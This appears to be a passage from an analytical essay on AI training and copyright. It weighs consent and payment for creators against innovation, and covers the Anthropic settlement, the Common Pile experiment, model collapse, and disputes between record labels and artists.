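The Campaign welcomed the deal on 5 September 2025, the day it was announced. In a statement quoted by IPWatchdog, the Campaign called the settlement "a huge victory" and hoped it would help set a precedent that "consent and compensation for works used in AI training are nonnegotiable". The article doesn't attribute these words to McTier.

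This is a reasonable hope about how companies will behave, but it's wrong as a description of what Anthropic settled. The payment was for pirated copies, and Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. A settlement also creates no legal precedent. This one covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025, and it doesn't set up licensing for future training or restrict training on lawfully acquired books, as Frankfurt Kurnit observed. The authors were compensated years after the copying, and receiving $3,000 doesn't change the fact that nobody had asked for their consent.

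Justin Nelson, a lawyer for the authors, made a stronger claim than the Campaign, telling Fortune (2025) that the deal "sets a precedent requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners". The Copyright Alliance (2025) was more careful and called the deal a victory for owners whose works AI companies pirate and then use.

Most creators couldn't have claimed anything. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a book qualified only if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries and its registration came before the download and within five years of publication.

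### The Copyright Office and the White House

The US Copyright Office took a position between the two sides in its 2025 report on training. It released a pre-publication version on 9 May (Center for Art Law, 2025), about six weeks before the California rulings. The Office thought that training would often be transformative, but that fairness would depend on details such as where the works came from and what the model was for. It thought a model for research or analysis would be unlikely to replace the works it was trained on. But a company would go beyond established fair use, in the Office's view, if it copied huge numbers of works to make commercial content that competes with them, especially if it got them illegally. This is fairly close to Chhabria's view.

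The White House is more favourable to developers. In its March 2026 framework, it says training should count as fair use but leaves the decision to the courts, according to the Recording Academy. It also asks Congress to explore ways for copyright owners to negotiate payment. But if training is fair use, owners have little to bargain with, because a developer can refuse to negotiate and train on their work anyway.

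Neither document binds a judge. ROSS cited a Justice Department statement on AI in its defence, and Thomson Reuters told the court that the statement didn't help ROSS, as reported in Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. ROSS lost. Congress could settle the matter by changing the law. Under a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, unauthorised training would not be fair use. That would support McTier's demand for consent far more than the TRAIN Act, which would only help owners find out whether their work was used.

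### Lawful but still wrong?

If the courts decide that all training on lawfully acquired work is fair use, a developer that trained on the illustrator's pictures without asking would have done nothing illegal. But it would still have denied the illustrator the choice McTier thinks they should have.

A licence can also fail McTier's standard, for example when a record label licenses its catalogue without asking the singers. Book authors may be better off because they often hold the training rights themselves, as Meta discovered. A contract an artist signed years ago can therefore affect how much choice they have.

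The moral argument can't rest on consent alone, though, because few people would say that a critic who quotes a novel in a hostile review did wrong by not asking. McTier's best reason for treating training differently is probably their claim about careers, since a model might do the author's job and a review doesn't. If so, the moral case depends on much the same evidence of lost work that the authors failed to present against Meta.

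## Would requiring permission and payment hold back innovation?

Requiring developers to get permission before training would probably slow some of them down, especially small ones. Generative AI would still be possible, because researchers have already built decent language models without unlicensed text. McTier answers the innovation objection mostly by discussing what innovation is for, and leaves the practical problem largely to the Campaign and its allies.

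In a July 2025 speech on his administration's AI Action Plan, President Trump said the United States couldn't have a successful AI programme if developers had to pay for every article or book a model learned from. He called this "not doable" and said China wasn't doing it, according to the transcript in IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*. The Recording Academy noted that the Plan itself doesn't address unlicensed training, so this was an informal remark rather than policy.

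OpenAI once went further and argued that training AI without copyrighted material was "impossible" because copyright covers nearly every kind of human expression. Briefly's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI*, a summary of an Engadget report, repeats the claim.

There is a serious argument that requiring permission and payment would hold back innovation. A scraped dataset can contain work by millions of people, many of whom a developer can't identify. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Anthropic could afford its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, but a start-up couldn't. A foreign competitor that ignored the requirement would also get the same material free.

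Trump exaggerated one part of the problem when he spoke of thousands of negotiations "for every time we use AI". A developer would normally agree a training licence once, before training, not every time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

### "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

The Campaign launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" on 22 January 2026 with full-page newspaper advertisements and a banner of television-style static that artists posted on social media. It had more than 700 signatories at the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026), and more than 1,000 by March. They included the actors Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, the band R.E.M., the novelists George Saunders and Jodi Picoult, and Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff against Anthropic. Two photographers' associations also joined.

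In their declaration, the signatories ask AI companies to get their material through licensing deals and partnerships, as some already do. "It is possible to have it all", they wrote, meaning both fast progress in AI and respect for creators' rights. Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) describes the declaration as aimed directly at these companies and any lawmakers tempted to weaken copyright for them. In its press release, the Campaign also calls for enforcement and a right to opt out of training.

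McTier's statement in that release begins, "Real innovation comes from the human motivation to change our lives." They said this kind of innovation creates jobs and economic growth, while AI companies endanger artists' careers and earn billions from their craft. The full text in Allegro includes a sentence that IPWatchdog's report left out, "Stealing someone's work isn't innovation, it's theft." McTier's language is as strong as the Campaign's and has the same legal weakness.

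This reply to Trump is incomplete. Plenty of people who build AI models also want to change lives, and a product can be innovative even if its maker obtained the materials wrongfully. McTier's argument is stronger when applied to economic losses. If unlicensed training destroys careers, those losses belong in any estimate of its economic effect, though McTier didn't offer one. They also said that America wins when technology companies and creators collaborate, but that advice is useful only if licensing is practical.

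In the release, the Campaign makes four further arguments in its own voice rather than McTier's. It argues that existing deals prove licensing works. It also argues that unlicensed training fills the internet with low-quality "AI slop", will eventually cause "model collapse" because models will have only other models' output to learn from, and threatens American competitiveness, including the "soft power" of US entertainment. McTier came close to the slop argument when they said that the static represented a future "bland and devoid of human creativity".

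The Campaign and Trump are partly talking about different industries when they discuss competitiveness. The United States could gain in AI and lose in film and music, or the reverse. How much a licensing rule would help foreign AI developers depends on what licences cost and how much worse a model gets without unlicensed work.

### Can the existing deals be extended to everyone?

AI companies have made many deals, at least in music, which is good evidence against the flat claim that requiring permission and payment is "not doable". Warner Music has agreements with the song generators Suno and Udio, Universal with Udio and Spotify, and Sony with the AI music company Klay, according to AXS TV's *31 Music Groups Warn Labels and Publishers to Stop Misusing Artist Rights*. Wieduwilt (2026), in *31 creator organizations demand consent and fair pay*, mentions a report that counted nearly 300 AI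 deals across the industry.

But music is probably the easiest case. A few companies control a large share of commercial recordings, so a developer can license an enormous catalogue through a handful of deals. Nobody controls a similar share of the pictures on personal websites. The illustrator with 300 pictures would need a separate agreement, and the legal fees might be more than the pictures are worth to the company. Meta had similar trouble with books, because individual authors usually held the rights.

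In a March 2026 reply to critics of the slogan, published by IPWatchdog, a writer taking the Copyright Alliance's side said that licensing independent creators' work on a large scale isn't new and that several practical methods exist, but didn't name any. Collecting societies, which license many creators' work together and share out the fees, are the obvious candidate. An illustrator who joined voluntarily would still have made a choice, and the developer would need one contract instead of thousands. But work by people who hadn't joined would remain off limits, so the developer would have less to train on than if it had scraped everything.

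### How good is a model trained only on permitted text?

Kandpal and colleagues tested this with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. Everything in it was meant to be in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. It includes research papers, computer code, government documents, old books and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The researchers left out AI-generated text because the legal status of output from models trained on unlicensed work is unsettled.

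They first trained small models that differed only in their training data. The model trained on their filtered data beat those trained on three earlier collections of open text in every test. A model trained on FineWeb, a well-regarded set of ordinary web pages, did better than theirs on most tests, but theirs did better on scientific and scholarly knowledge.

They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on one trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. It beat models of the same size and amount of training on more than half the tests, and was far better at writing code. It did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, probably because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sport. This supports the developers' argument, because people rarely put an open licence on that kind of writing,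 and it seems to be useful for training.

The supply of text was a bigger problem. To train the second model on two trillion tokens, the researchers reused the same mixture, repeating some sources up to 16 times. The model still kept up with Llama 2, a Meta model given the same amount of training. But Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat it on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues reasonably say this isn't a fair test of the data, since Qwen3 had 18 times the training, but a company choosing what to build would still care about the gap.

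The models that Comma matched date from 2023 and 2024, and the leading models are now far ahead. So the experiment shows that a developer can make a useful language model without unlicensed text, but not that it can make one of the best. A licensing rule would be less restrictive than the experiment. The Common Pile is roughly what a developer can get without negotiating or paying, and under a licensing rule it could also buy access to newspapers, recent novels and photo libraries.

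OpenAI's claim holds in a narrow sense, because a developer may well need copyrighted work, but that doesn't mean the work has to be unlicensed. Much of the Common Pile is under copyright, and the copyright holders have given permission in advance.

Open licences don't fully satisfy the three Cs either. The owner has consented to every use, but may never have thought about AI when choosing the licence. Anyone who shares the dataset can credit its sources fairly easily, but nobody gets paid.

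Someone can also repost another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant, which the researchers call "license laundering". If a fan did that with the illustrator's pictures, the pictures could end up in a dataset whose makers believed everything in it was properly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several large sources because the licences might be wrong, but they warn that some unsuitable material may still have got through.

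### Would models collapse without new human work?

Model collapse is real, but the Campaign describes an extreme version of it. A generative model produces common things more reliably than rare ones, so its output is a little less varied than the work it learned from. If a developer trains the next model on that output, rare things become even rarer. In pictures, unusual styles and subjects would disappear first.

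Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in each round as a mixture:

*training data = (1 − λ) × human work + λ × model output*

λ is the share of training data that comes from a model. If λ is 1 in every round, with no human work, collapse is inevitable, and in theory a language model ends up giving a single output. Training can remain stable if λ stays below a limit that depends on the task. Xie and Hu suggest that models for low-risk creative work could use 60% to 90% synthetic data if the output stays varied, but that models for medical, legal or financial reasoning should use at most 10%.

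Researchers disagree about how much human work protects against model collapse. According to the survey of earlier research in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some have found that errors level off if developers keep all the old data and add to it, while others argue that this only delays collapse and that each round of training may need fresh human work. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the quality of the first model and the growth of the training set also matter.

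The Campaign warns that models could be left with "nothing but synthetic material and slop" to learn from. That is unlikely, because developers already hold huge archives of human work, which they would still have if artists stopped producing more. The leading models have improved enormously, contrary to AppleInsider's claim in its article on the launch that AI-generated content has got progressively worse as models trained on each other's output. A milder version of the Campaign's argument is reasonable. Without new human work, models would have less information about new styles and events, and their output might slowly become less varied.

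Licensing would help with this only indirectly. Xie and Hu recommend recording where all synthetic data came from, and a developer that licenses work from known artists has a better idea of which work was made by a person. But licensing wouldn't do much about slop. A song generator trained entirely on licensed recordings could produce just as many dull songs and compete with just as many musicians.

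### Would artists get the money?

In February 2026 two policy specialists, Hogg and Garcia (2026), criticised the slogan in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, asking what the theft was supposed to be. If it is the scraping, they wrote, the questions are about consent and access to data. If it is the training, the questions are about fair use. If it is the output, they are about how often models reproduce protected work and how to prevent this. Their criticism of the word is fair, although the Campaign's demand for licences before training is clear enough.

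Their economic objection is more serious. They predicted that mandatory licensing would favour media companies with big catalogues and technology companies that can afford to negotiate, and would marginalise start-ups, researchers, small publishers and working creators. They cited Universal Music's 2007 attempt to remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song as evidence of how large rights holders behave.

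The reply in IPWatchdog dismissed such examples as old and cherry-picked. Its better argument was that independent artists are even worse off if training needs no licence, because they then have nothing to offer in a negotiation. That seems right for artists who own their work. A right to refuse is worth having even if few companies would pay much for permission.

The payments could be very small. Glyn Moody argued this about a similar British campaign in Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"*. He reasoned that any fee has to be divided among a vast number of works, and he expected collecting societies or corporate intermediaries to handle the money. If a developer paid $1 billion for five billion pictures (invented but generous figures), the illustrator would get $60 for all 300. That wouldn't replace a single lost commission, so for many artists consent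 may be the most valuable of the three Cs.

### When the label agrees and the singer doesn't

Many artists don't control the right to give that consent. On 22 June 2026, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to record labels and music publishers, coordinated by the European Music Managers Alliance. They made three demands:

- **Consent:** artists and songwriters must specifically agree before anyone uses their work, voice or likeness in connection with AI.
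- **Fair pay:** those who take part must share in the profits.
- **Transparency:** they must get clear information about a deal before they have to decide.

The signatories complained that companies were telling artists they would be opted in by default and that they were making AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. They also accused the labels and publishers of hypocrisy for demanding permission from AI companies without asking their own artists for permission.

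AXS TV cites examples from earlier Billboard reporting. A contract from B1 Recordings, a dance label owned by Sony, granted "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use a recording in generative AI, including for training. The music lawyer Jason Boyarski said some labels already believed they "technically don't need special approvals to train". Another lawyer, Audrey Benoualid, said deals were starting to treat training differently from output. AXS TV adds that many announcements say artists can keep their name or likeness out of what a model produces, but rarely mention training.

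IFPI, the global trade body for record companies, replied that its members were leading the fight for artists' rights through lawsuits, lobbying and licences that return revenue to artists and songwriters. This partly addresses pay, but it doesn't explain why a label shouldn't ask artists for permission first.

The dispute divides the Campaign's own members, which include both the American Federation of Musicians and the record labels' US trade body, the RIAA. The union is suing Universal, Warner Records and Atlantic Records, alleging that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them. The union's October campaign asks the labels for consent, credit and compensation.

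The Campaign's protest against Suno on 3 June 2026 looks awkward because Warner, a major label, had already made a deal with the company. The Campaign's plane and mobile billboard appeared on the day Suno announced more than $400 million in new funding, as The Trichordist reported. "Say no to Suno" is a fair demand from an artist who was never asked for permission, but it is odd coming from a coalition whose main remedy is licensing by copyright owners.

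If the illustrator has sold the copyright in 200 of the 300 pictures to a publisher, an opt-in rule would require the AI company to ask the publisher about those pictures. Unless the illustrator's contract prevented it, the publisher could agree, keep the whole fee and leave the illustrator's name out of the records. The company would then have obeyed the rule, but the illustrator would have none of the three Cs for two-thirds of their work.

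Performers may still have some rights when a label owns their recording. The Trichordist argues that the label doesn't automatically own the performer's right of publicity, which protects a person's identity from commercial use. That right could matter when a model imitates a recognisable singer, but it's less clear that it would let a session drummer stop a label from licensing a recording for training.

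Neither McTier nor the Campaign appears to have replied publicly to the June letter. McTier holds that artists should choose whether a model trains on their work, which is closer to the signatories' position than to the labels'. The Campaign would find it harder to take sides, since it works by consensus and its members include groups representing both labels and musicians.

Requiring the artist's agreement as well as the owner's would fix the problem in principle. It would also make licensing harder, because one recording can involve a singer, several songwriters and many session players. Trump's complaint about endless negotiations would become more accurate. Union contracts are probably the most practical way around this. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA and the major labels reached a tentative agreement requiring consent and minimum pay before a label releases a recording with a digital replica of a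 singer's voice. A similar clause for training would give musicians a say without requiring every AI company to contact each of them.
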